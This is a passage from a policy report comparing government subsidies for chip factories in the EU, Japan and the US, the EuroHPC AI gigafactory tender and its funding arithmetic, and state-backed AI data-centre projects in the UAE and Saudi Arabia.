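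An important project of common European interest (IPCEI) is closer to a joint programme. Several member states put together linked projects, which can spread work across borders, and the Commission assesses them as a group. Each state still pays its own participants, so a poorer state cannot draw on a richer one's budget. Lotito counts two such programmes in microelectronics, from 2018 and 2023, with 98 projects in 14 member states. They involve €10 billion of aid, which governments hoped would bring in another €20.2 billion of private investment.

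Under the Chips Act, if the Council, in which national governments vote, declares a supply crisis, the Commission can issue priority-rated orders. These require certain fabs to make chips for critical sectors before filling other contracts. A member state that paid for a fab has no better claim to these chips than one that paid nothing, so the rule gives other member states some protection that they would otherwise lack when relying on a plant abroad.

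It is unclear how well this would work. Lotito cites the Court of Auditors' finding in 2025 that the crisis tools were not ready for use. That autumn, Chinese export controls interrupted the chipmaker Nexperia's supplies to Europe. Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne* argues that the interruption exposed the lack of an effective monitoring system. A priority order also can't help if no European fab makes the missing chip.

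### TSMC's plant in Dresden

One plant in Dresden accounts for about a third of the aid the Commission has approved for chip factories. Its owner, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), is a joint venture between TSMC, the German firms Bosch and Infineon, and NXP of the Netherlands. The project was to cost more than €10 billion, with TSMC holding 70% and the other three firms 10% each, according to fDi Intelligence.

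Germany is to pay €5 billion, about half the cost of the plant. This makes it the largest single contributor, but it receives no shares. TSMC approved an investment of up to €3.5 billion for its 70% stake, and each of the other partners planned to invest up to €500 million.

In return, Germany and the EU get the conditions described in the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024):

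- ESMC must run the plant as an open foundry, so any customer can place orders, and must give small companies and universities special access.
- It must accept priority-rated orders in a crisis.
- It must share profits with Germany if they exceed current expectations.
- It committed to apply for the status of Open EU Foundry, which obliges it to keep investing in new technology and training in the EU. It has since received that status, according to Design & Reuse.

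The announced conditions include no penalty for a late start or for unused capacity. The profit-sharing rule returns money to Germany only if the plant does better than expected. If demand is weak, Germany will have paid the same grant for fewer chips.

ESMC expects to start production by the end of 2027 and to reach full capacity, 480,000 wafers a year, by 2029. If the plant ran at full capacity for ten years, the grant would come to roughly €1,000 per wafer. It will make chips in the 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre generations, mainly for cars and industrial equipment, so it will make Europe's carmakers less dependent on Asian fabs but add little to the supply of advanced AI processors.

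Germany's grant for Infineon's own new fab in the same city covers a much smaller share of the cost, up to €920 million of a €3.5 billion investment, or 26%, according to the European Commission (2025). One likely reason is that TSMC could more easily have built elsewhere, so attracting it took more aid. Adhimi's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m State aid* reports that Germany has also granted €495 million to the American foundry GlobalFoundries for a project in Dresden. The same EU rules apply to all three plants, despite their different owners and levels of support.

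### Kumamoto and Rapidus

Japan had already used a similar model for TSMC's plant in Kumamoto. TSMC owns about 86.5% of the joint venture there, and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold the rest. The government offered up to ¥476 billion for the first fab and ¥732 billion for the second. At the exchange rate of early 2024, the two amounts together equaled about 40% of the more than $20 billion the partners planned to invest.

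The first Kumamoto fab began volume production in December 2024, about three years after TSMC announced it. Dresden will take more than four years if it stays on schedule. Japan also sets clearer conditions for what happens after a fab opens. A subsidised company must keep producing for at least ten years and respond to requests for more chips when supply is tight, and the government can demand its money back if the company breaks these commitments. Construction of the second Kumamoto fab started later than planned, and in February 2026 TSMC said it intended to make 3-nanometre chips there, a much newer generation than in the original plan.

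Rapidus is a riskier project. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027 but has never run a commercial fab, and it relies on process technology from IBM in the United States and on research with imec. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion, and the Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025. The government commissioned much of the early work as research, so it owned much of the equipment, and it has since become a shareholder.

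The two projects depend on foreign partners in different ways. In Kumamoto, TSMC brings its process, managers and customers. Rapidus keeps control in Japan, but its partner IBM no longer runs fabs, so it can supply only research results and engineers' advice. Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. It still has to show that it can produce usable chips in volume and sell them in competition with TSMC, which already does both.

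### American grants and limits on expansion in China

The US CHIPS and Science Act also pays foreign companies to build in the United States. By the end of 2024 the US Department of Commerce had awarded about $30.6 billion to 19 companies, according to *Wired for Resilience* (Harithas 2025). Two foreign companies, TSMC ($6.6 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion), accounted for more than a third of the total. Intel's award was the largest, at up to $7.86 billion. In 2025 Congress raised the Act's tax credit from 25% to 35% of eligible investment.

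An award sets the maximum a company can receive, and the government pays it out as the company reaches agreed milestones. Intel had received $2.2 billion of CHIPS Act money by August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to convert the rest of its award, together with money from a defence programme, into a stake of about 10% in the company. The deal also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion already paid. A government can drop repayment terms, especially when the recipient is in difficulty and the government wants it to survive.

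The Act also bars recipients from substantially expanding chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, a recipient may not increase an advanced plant's capacity in those countries by 5% or more. For older generations of chip the limit is 10%, and a company may exceed it or build a new plant only if at least 85% of the output serves the local market. Commerce can reclaim the whole grant if a recipient breaks these rules or knowingly engages in certain joint research or technology licensing with companies that the United States considers a security concern.

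These rules matter most to South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory fabs in China and both accepted American grants. The United States gained some control over Korean companies' investments in China without any change to Korean law. However, the limits apply only to companies that accept a grant, so a company that values growth in China more can decline it.

Congress gave the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund $500 million over five years for work with allies. That equals about 1.3% of the $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and it had to cover telecommunications as well as chips. The State Department used the chip money partly to assess how countries such as Costa Rica, Vietnam and the Philippines could expand assembly and testing, and to train workers there. This can make it easier for companies to build factories in those countries, but the sum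 is too small to pay for a modern fab.

### Investment promised in trade deals

In 2025 and 2026 the United States began asking other countries to finance industry on American soil in exchange for lower tariffs. The sums are far larger than the CHIPS Act's, but they include different kinds of funding and are spread across several industries.

Japan promised $550 billion, mostly as loans, guarantees and equity from state-backed lenders, and bears much of the financial risk. The US president chooses the projects after a committee led by the commerce secretary makes recommendations and consults Japan. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the United States may respond with higher tariffs. The two countries divide the cash flow equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%.

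Chips are only one possible use of this money. The first three projects, announced in February 2026 and worth about $36 billion, were a gas power plant in Ohio, an oil export terminal in Texas and a factory for synthetic industrial diamonds in Georgia. None of the three makes chips, though the power plant may supply data centres and the diamonds can go into chipmaking tools.

South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding. The other $200 billion is cash investment, capped at $20 billion a year to protect the Korean currency. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods because the National Assembly had not yet passed a law to carry out the deal.

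Taiwan's deal depends more on companies. They are expected to invest $250 billion, and the government is to support up to another $250 billion with credit guarantees. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariff. After construction, the limit is 1.5 times its new capacity. The exemption gives TSMC a reason to start construction as well as announce it, which the investment figure alone does not.

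In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs on individual countries did not authorise them. The administration still had other tariff powers, including one that it can use on chips, but the decision weakened the threat that had produced the pledges. Trade deals can therefore lose force even if no fab is cancelled. The money also goes in one direction, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan helping to pay for capacity in the United States. None of the three has published terms that give it a right to the output of that capacity in a shortage.

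### Attempts to avoid outbidding one another

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 partly to avoid a subsidy race in chips. In December 2022 they agreed to exchange information about public support for the chip industry and to set up an early-warning system for supply problems.

In April 2024 the two sides reported that the warning system had helped them follow the markets for gallium and germanium after China introduced export licences for both metals. They have published much less about the subsidy exchange. Neither side has released the information it gave the other about its support programmes, or identified an award that it reduced, moved or refused because of the exchange.

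The information exchange was unlikely to have a large effect because neither government needed the other's consent for a grant and there was no ceiling on aid. Sharing information can by itself stop a company from exaggerating a rival offer, but a government can also use that information to work out how much it has to offer to win. The exchange would probably have done more if officials had compared applications before they fixed the awards and had agreed on a common limit on the share of costs that public money could cover.

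In April 2024 the two sides extended both arrangements for three years, so they formally run until 2027. But the Council's ministers have not met since then, and the Trump administration has preferred to use tariffs to negotiate investment.

EU state-aid control is the stronger restraint, because a member state breaks the law if it pays a subsidy without approval. It stops Germany and France from outbidding each other beyond the funding gap. It does less to limit bidding against governments outside the EU, because a generous American or Japanese offer can widen the gap that a European government is allowed to fill. If only Europe lowered its limit, the company could build the plant on another continent.

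### What governments announced and what they paid for

Official totals often include private investment as well as public money, and money promised as well as money paid. The European Commission says that public and private investors have committed more than €52 billion to production facilities under the Chips Act. An Austrian official quoted in news.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren* said that about the same amount of EU and national money had already been paid out. The Commission's description is more plausible, because the state aid it had approved came to less than a third of that amount and most of the plants were still under construction.

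Austria reserved €2.8 billion for chip projects but has awarded only about €550 million of it, to ams Osram and Infineon. Officials don't know whether companies will apply for the rest. The government has moved the deadline for awards from 2031 to 2035, partly because the EU's checks can take years.

Some of the largest announced projects have not produced a factory. Germany had offered Intel almost €10 billion for two advanced fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in 2025, along with a packaging plant in Poland. Germany had not paid the grant, so it lost time but no money. In France, the Commission approved €2.9 billion in 2023 for a joint plant of STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, but the project then stalled. In the United States, Intel has delayed the opening of its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. Paying grants in instalments limits the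 public loss in such cases, but the planned chip production is still lost or delayed.

The plants that do go ahead may not raise Europe's share of world production much. The Act was meant to help double that share to 20% by 2030. According to Alliancy, it rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, and the Court of Auditors projected 11.7% for 2030. Lotito cites a model in the Commission's evaluation that projects Europe's share of manufacturing capacity at about 8% in 2030. In this model, European capacity grows by 38%, but capacity in the rest of the world grows about as fast. The auditors measured revenue and the evaluation measured capacity, so the forecasts are not directly comparable, but both are far below 20%.

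Annual chip investment in the EU rose to about five times its level before the Act, according to the evaluation, so the missed target does not prove that the grants failed. Some of that increase might have come anyway, given the worldwide boom in chip spending. The evaluation also covered only about two years, which is too short to judge factories that take four years or more to build. The evidence so far suggests that subsidies attracted projects, but it doesn't yet show that they made Europe less dependent on foreign chips.

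### The revision of the Chips Act

The European Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026 to replace the first Chips Act. It would keep the joint research, the subsidised factories and the crisis tools, but put more emphasis on demand for the chips. According to *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), the first Act focused too much on building very large factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand.

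Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when buying equipment for critical infrastructure. Design centres, toolmakers and packaging plants could more easily qualify for the aid that has mostly gone to fabs. In a crisis, the EU could issue priority orders and buy chips jointly, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026).

The plan most relevant to AI is for a fab that would combine leading-edge chip production with advanced packaging. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives it the highest priority and suggests that pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro* reports that a draft seen by Bloomberg described a €30 billion fab for 3-nanometre chips, funded by the Commission, member states and companies. This plan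 would come much closer to a jointly funded commercial fab than the Dresden project, where Germany alone pays the public share.

The EU would still need a company that can run the fab. No European firm makes 3-nanometre chips, and the draft would have let the Commission exclude non-EU companies from strategic projects that span several member states. If lawmakers keep that restriction and apply it strictly, the fab could not follow the Dresden model and would have to license foreign technology, as Rapidus does. 3-nanometre chips would also be several generations old by the time the fab opened.

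All 27 member states called the 20% target for 2030 unrealistic in a September 2025 declaration, and the Austrian official quoted by news.at said that the EU no longer pursues it. But the Commission's proposal still presents the new law as a way to help reach the target.

The main dispute is over money. The draft put the necessary public and private investment at €120 billion by 2035, but the EU has not settled its own contribution after 2027. The Commission wants to use a new European Competitiveness Fund, in which chips would compete with priorities such as defence research. On 2 December 2026 the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, called for a separate chip budget within that fund and for permits within twelve months, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Parliament and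 the member states aim to agree by the second quarter of 2027.

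## How European governments buy computing time together

European states pay for chip factories separately, but since 2018 they have bought supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the body behind the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. In July 2026 EuroHPC began a larger and different project when it invited private consortia to build up to seven AI gigafactories, from which the EU and its member states will buy computing time.

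### Members, votes and shares of time

EuroHPC's members are the EU, the participating states and several industry associations. Any EU member state can apply to join, as can countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes, such as Norway. The EU contributes up to €4.12 billion from its current budget, and the participating states must at least match its contribution, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

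The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and running costs of the most powerful supercomputers, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. EuroHPC owns these machines, in some cases together with the paying states, and a national computing centre runs them. The EU and the states divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC awards the EU's share through open competitions, while each state decides who uses its share.

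The EU holds half of the votes on EuroHPC's Governing Board and the participating states hold the other half. Most decisions on gigafactories, including the choice of consortia, need the agreement of the EU and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. Participating states outside the EU have no vote on these matters.

In the public supervision of a particular gigafactory, the EU holds half the votes, and the contributing states share the other half in proportion to how much each has promised to pay. A decision needs 75% of all votes, so the EU can always block one. If the only two contributing states promise €120 million and €80 million, they hold 30% and 20% of the votes, and only the first can block a decision alone.

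### From AI factories to gigafactories

In 2024 the EU allowed EuroHPC to set up AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are now 19 in 16 member states, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give users elsewhere remote access. They offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

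The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) that AI factories were too small for frontier AI. It said even the most advanced would have at most 25,000 advanced processors, enough only for "middle-range" models. The resulting law, Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 of January 2026, defines the scale of a gigafactory as at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

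The law also shifts most of the project's cost from public funders to a private consortium. The EU may contribute no more than 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including electricity and staff.

The law allowed EuroHPC to use the EU's contribution to buy part of the equipment and own it for at least five years. In the call, EuroHPC chose the other option and committed to buying computing time. Governments therefore don't have to dispose of outdated chips, but they own none of the equipment when the contract ends.

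The new law also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts that all the consortia can use to buy scarce parts such as AI processors. Seven sites ordering together would get more attention from suppliers than one, but they would still be a small customer compared with the large American cloud companies.

The Commission proposed the amendment without an impact assessment. It considered the amendment too narrow to need one, and called it the only way to keep a promise that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had made in February 2025. Without an assessment, the Commission did not have to compare gigafactories with alternatives such as more AI factories or vouchers for commercial cloud services.

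### How the call for tenders works

Before the call, 18 member states signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC. The list from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) includes the EU's five most populous countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), its three Nordic members (Sweden, Denmark and Finland) and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania). The other seven are Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia. Under the agreement, EuroHPC acts as their agent, running the tender and signing the contracts in their names.

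A state that wants to host a site must promise to match the EU's funding for it. If no consortium in that state wins, the state owes nothing, according to answers that EuroHPC JU published before the call. It may still buy time at a winning site in another country on the terms of the joint contract.

EuroHPC published the call on 30 July 2026 with two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large sites. The call measures site capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer chip that does the work of seven H100s counts as seven. The table shows the requirements and the EU's contribution for each site, taken from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), and the revised deadlines.

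| | Medium-sized site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power for the equipment in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money in phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
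| Further EU money in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

All bids were originally due on 12 November. On 5 November, EuroHPC confirmed a deadline of 3 December for large sites and extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to February (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It wanted to give all member states time to finish their national budget procedures and commit the money. The delay suggests that some governments had signed the agreement before securing the funds.

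EuroHPC keeps bids confidential and gives no information about awards until it has notified the bidders, so an official list of bidders is unlikely before then. An informal survey in 2025 drew 76 non-binding expressions of interest.

Independent experts first score each bid out of 100 for quality. Technical plans count for 40%, finances for 40% and the expected benefit to Europe for 20%, and a bid that scores below 60 is eliminated. Quality then makes up half of the final score, the site's size and services a quarter, and price a quarter. Because chips differ in speed, EuroHPC divides each hourly price by the chip's performance. The bid with the lowest adjusted price gets 100 points for price, and one that is 25% higher gets 80, which lowers its final score by five points.

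According to EuroHPC's answers, member states have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, but their representatives sit on the Governing Board, which approves the winners. EuroHPC's executive director may also propose departures from the experts' ranking. If a state has enough money for only one site, a second bid from that country fails even if it outscores winners elsewhere.

A winning consortium signs a framework contract lasting up to six and a half years. It has up to 18 months to install the first chips and pass a technical audit. Governments then pay for computing time over five years. If money for the second phase becomes available, the consortium has 12 months to expand the site.

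### What the public money adds up to

The EU can contribute up to €5 billion, with up to €500 million for each of four projects and up to €1 billion for each of three others. Matching national money could bring public funding to €10 billion, and EuroHPC expects the programme to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. The €30 billion total is about €4.3 billion per site, in line with EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4–5 billion.

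Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm. It consists of the first-phase payments, four of €100 million and three of €200 million. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which lawmakers have not yet agreed on, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC.

The 17% limit could also keep the EU's spending below €5 billion. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need computing equipment worth at least €5.9 billion. All seven sites together would need €29.4 billion of equipment, almost the entire €30 billion, which would leave little for buildings and grid connections. The consortia will either have to invest more than EuroHPC expects or receive less than the maximum.

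Governments start paying only when a site is ready to operate, so the consortium must first raise the construction money from investors and lenders. Adding the public and private sums together as if both paid for construction is therefore misleading. The public contract makes banks more willing to lend because it guarantees some income. But in the first phase, that guaranteed income is at most about €200 million for a medium-sized site and €400 million for a large one, including the EU's payment and an equal national payment.

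### What one state gets for €100 million

Suppose a state pays €100 million for first-phase time at a medium-sized site. Half of the hours are for a managed platform on which researchers and developers train and adapt models. The other half are for ready-made AI services, intended mainly for public offices and small firms. In an example in its specifications, EuroHPC uses prices of €2.50 per chip-hour for the platform and €3.50 for the services. These are illustrations and not offers, but they make the calculation possible:

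- The average price is (€2.50 + €3.50) ÷ 2 = €3.00 per chip-hour.
- The state receives €100 million ÷ €3.00 = 33.3 million chip-hours over five years, or about 6.7 million a year.
- A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 760 chips running day and night.

About 3.3 million chip-hours a year, half of the total, are for the development platform. The state could use them to give nine research teams a year 512 chips each for 30 days, or to give one project 10,000 chips for two weeks. EuroHPC asks consortia to make large blocks of chips available for such large projects, but only on a best-efforts basis, so a state can't count on getting 10,000 chips at once.

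The site in EuroHPC's example has 50,000 chips, so the state would get about 1.5% of its capacity, and the EU would get the same for its own €100 million. The EU and the states can together pay the equivalent of 34% of the equipment's cost, but they would get less than 34% of the time because the hourly price also has to cover electricity, staff, the building, interest and profit.

The state decides who uses its hours. EuroHPC allocates the EU's half, which is free for public bodies, for industrial research under certain EU programmes, and for innovation by small and growing firms. It can also give EU time to projects that develop open frontier models and are chosen through a Europe-wide competition.

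For the second phase, the parties adjust the price per unit of performance with a formula:

new price = old price × (0.2 + 0.8 × change in producer prices × change in the market price of AI computing)

Each change is the new index divided by the old one. If the market price of AI computing halves and producer prices stay the same, governments pay 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of the old price, a 40% reduction compared with the market's 50%. The formula protects the consortium from part of a price fall and could leave governments paying more than commercial customers.

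### Conditions on ownership, security and AI safety

Every site must be in the EU. The company that leads a consortium must be under European control, and the company that hosts the site must be established in a member state. Other members and suppliers may come from countries associated with certain EU programmes, from any OECD country, or from countries that cooperate with the EU through arrangements such as Pax Silica. American companies can therefore join or supply a consortium but not lead one.

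The site operator must keep its operational data in the EU and protect it from access under foreign law. Qualified staff of the host or lead company must do the critical technical work within the EU. Consortia may not subcontract core operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU.

The specifications contain a large exception for major customers. An American cloud company, for example, could rent part of a gigafactory and offer its own services there without meeting all the rules on European control and data. The exception makes it easier to fill the site, but a European-owned gigafactory could then devote much of its capacity to the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

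Rules on screening users still apply to the whole site, including the capacity that such companies rent. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site, must approve any access agreement with an organisation from outside the EU that might threaten European security or autonomy. It must also approve substantial changes of ownership or purpose, and regularly monitors the types of users on the site. Governments thus get some power over a private data centre, while the contract lasts, for a fairly small payment.

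The conditions on AI safety are weaker. Sites must comply with the AI Act, and bidders can earn points for offering customers safeguards, safety tools and ways to audit their systems. But the award criteria give no points for testing new models for dangerous capabilities or for reporting large training runs to the authorities. User screening is meant to protect European interests, so a European developer with a risky model could pass it.

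A gigafactory could train models that the AI Act treats as a systemic risk. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. At this rate, the smallest permitted site would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. The 760 chips in the example would need a little over a year, if each were as fast as an H100. The developer would have the same duties under the Act if it trained the model in a commercial data centre.

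### Chips, customers, electricity and scale

The programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, but it will probably start with American chips. EuroHPC's specifications give performance scores for 11 processors, all designed by Nvidia, AMD or Google. As a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia.

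In response to this dependence, EuroHPC expects each site to run European-controlled software within four years of opening, and it encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase. The incentive is small, since the criterion covering European technology and autonomy is worth at most 6 of the 100 points in the final score, and supply-chain security is worth 1.6. European software would make it easier to change cloud providers, but it would not help if the United States restricted chip exports.

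Demand is a greater financial risk. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt American data centre, seven sites at their minimum power would cost about $8 billion a year. If all €10 billion of public money arrives and is spread over five years, it will provide €2 billion a year. Other customers would then have to cover around 70% of the cost, or a larger share if European electricity is more expensive. If those customers don't come, the private investors bear most of the loss.

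EuroHPC has tried to limit this risk by having financial experts check each business plan and starting with smaller sites. But it requires little experience. A consortium needs to have built and run only one 5-megawatt data centre in the past three years, and the smallest gigafactory must eventually have 24 times as much power.

Most of the announced total is expected to come from funders other than the EU. The EU's full €5 billion would be about 17% of the total, and the €1 billion that is firm is only about 3%. The Chips Act also relies mostly on money from others, and the Court of Auditors put the Commission's share of its expected funds at 5%.

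At full load, the seven sites would use at least 930 megawatts, or about 8 terawatt-hours a year. This is only about 0.3% of the EU's electricity consumption, so the difficulty is mainly local. Each site needs a strong grid connection, which can take years to get in parts of Europe. EuroHPC asks for evidence of grid capacity and accepts a smaller power supply if the bidder can justify it. Sustainability counts for 2 of the 100 final points.

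Newer chips need less power for the same work, but they also make the size requirements easier to meet. EuroHPC counts one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, from 2026, as 7.26 H100s. A large site could reach its final minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents with fewer than 14,000 of these chips. The minimum is this low because the EU defined a gigafactory by comparison with its own supercomputers, which leading AI developers don't use as a benchmark. The largest of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

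The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Consortia earn extra points for building far above the minimum, up to 200,000 H100-equivalents at a large site, but the EU does not pay more for the additional chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend about as much in a week as the EU and its member states plan to spend on the whole programme.

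Spreading the money over seven sites makes each one smaller. Together the sites must reach at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, but the largest single site has to reach only 100,000. This matters most to developers training frontier models, because the chips used in training have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place. It makes little difference to a hospital running an existing model or a start-up adapting one.

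EuroHPC expects the sites to be in at least seven member states, and it gives extra credit to bids that span several countries and serve more regions. This is practical because seven connections of 120–150 megawatts are easier to find than one of 930, and a failure at one site leaves the others running. But the funding rules alone would spread the sites, because the host states provide most of the matching money. A single large site would require many parliaments to pay for a data centre in another country, whereas at present they can choose whether to buy time there.

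## Data centres built under agreements between governments

The EU's gigafactories will stand on the territory of the governments that buy computing time on them. In the Persian Gulf, by contrast, the United States licenses the export of the chips, the host country supplies land, electricity and much of the capital, and companies build and run the site. The host gets processors that it can't buy without American permission, in exchange for investment in the United States and some American influence over who uses the technology abroad.

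### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest such project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which the two governments announced in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, the AI company leading the project, so the company is not clearly separate from the government.

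Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus, which is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42 is building this first phase with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything beyond it "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). News reports often confuse the campus with its first phase, including when they report the cost. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gave $30 billion as the minimum for all 5 gigawatts, while Reuters gave $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters' version is more plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that a complete one-gigawatt site costs about $30 billion.

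The campus may not have started running yet, even in part. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the data-centre company Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand capacity to customers within the year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the capacity due by the end of the year at 500 megawatts, but the other reports agree on 200. In late October The National still found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

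Electricity for the first phase looks more secure. At full load, one gigawatt of data centres would use almost three times as much power as all the UAE's data centres do today. The country has financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres. The full campus would need electricity equal to a quarter of current national consumption, and most of that supply doesn't exist yet.

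The number of chips is less certain. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, according to Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms*. That report doesn't make clear whether the 35,000 is a combined total, but Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gives the same number for Humain alone. According to Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, but he didn't say how many chips it contained.

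Even if G42 is allowed to buy all 35,000 chips, they would not fill the first two buildings. Humain expects about 6,000 chips of the same family to need 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 82 megawatts, or two-fifths of the buildings' 200. Using the remaining capacity depends on further licences, or on American companies bringing in chips under their own licences, as Microsoft already can.

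American companies are also likely to be the main users. According to press reports of the preliminary deal in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The ambassador has said that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That figure includes everyone living within reach of the campus's network, whether or not they will get computing time.

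The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI. That is about a quarter of the country's annual output each year, so much of the money may never arrive, or may be relabelled investment that Emirati funds would have made anyway. Some projects are specific enough to check. For example, the Abu Dhabi company Aleria is installing 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States and plans to expand to 16,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026).

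The chip approvals came with security and reporting duties, but the two governments have said little about the details. The duties may resemble those in a 2024 American rule, which let the Commerce Department approve a foreign data centre in advance if the operator gave detailed information about its customers and security, and if the host government gave assurances that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The UAE has also pledged to align its national security rules with American standards (Heidlage and Kolluru, *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*), and it joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Since November 2026, a US rule has required foreign data centres to check who owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

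These duties are meant to stop chips and computing power from reaching China, and don't protect the campus from missiles. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's military named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. According to Reuters' sources, officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, some underground, though G42 says work is going as planned. Dispersal would make the campus harder to destroy, but it would also raise the cost, make large training runs less efficient and give American inspectors more places to check.

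### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has built its plans around one state company, Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51% of Humain, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned the other 49% since November 2026.

Humain already runs a cloud on Nvidia chips for Saudi government and business customers, and a separate system with AMD chips is live, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). But the company is far from its target of 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, reported in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its expanded order from Nvidia, announced in October 2026, covers 84 megawatts, or 5% of that target. Only the first 14 megawatts were due to start arriving in 2026, and the other 70 still depend on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with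 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| | UAE-US AI Campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term plan | 5 gigawatts | more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 |
| Next target | 200 megawatts in 2026 | 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 |
| Confirmed in operation | none by late October 2026 | several systems, total power not published |
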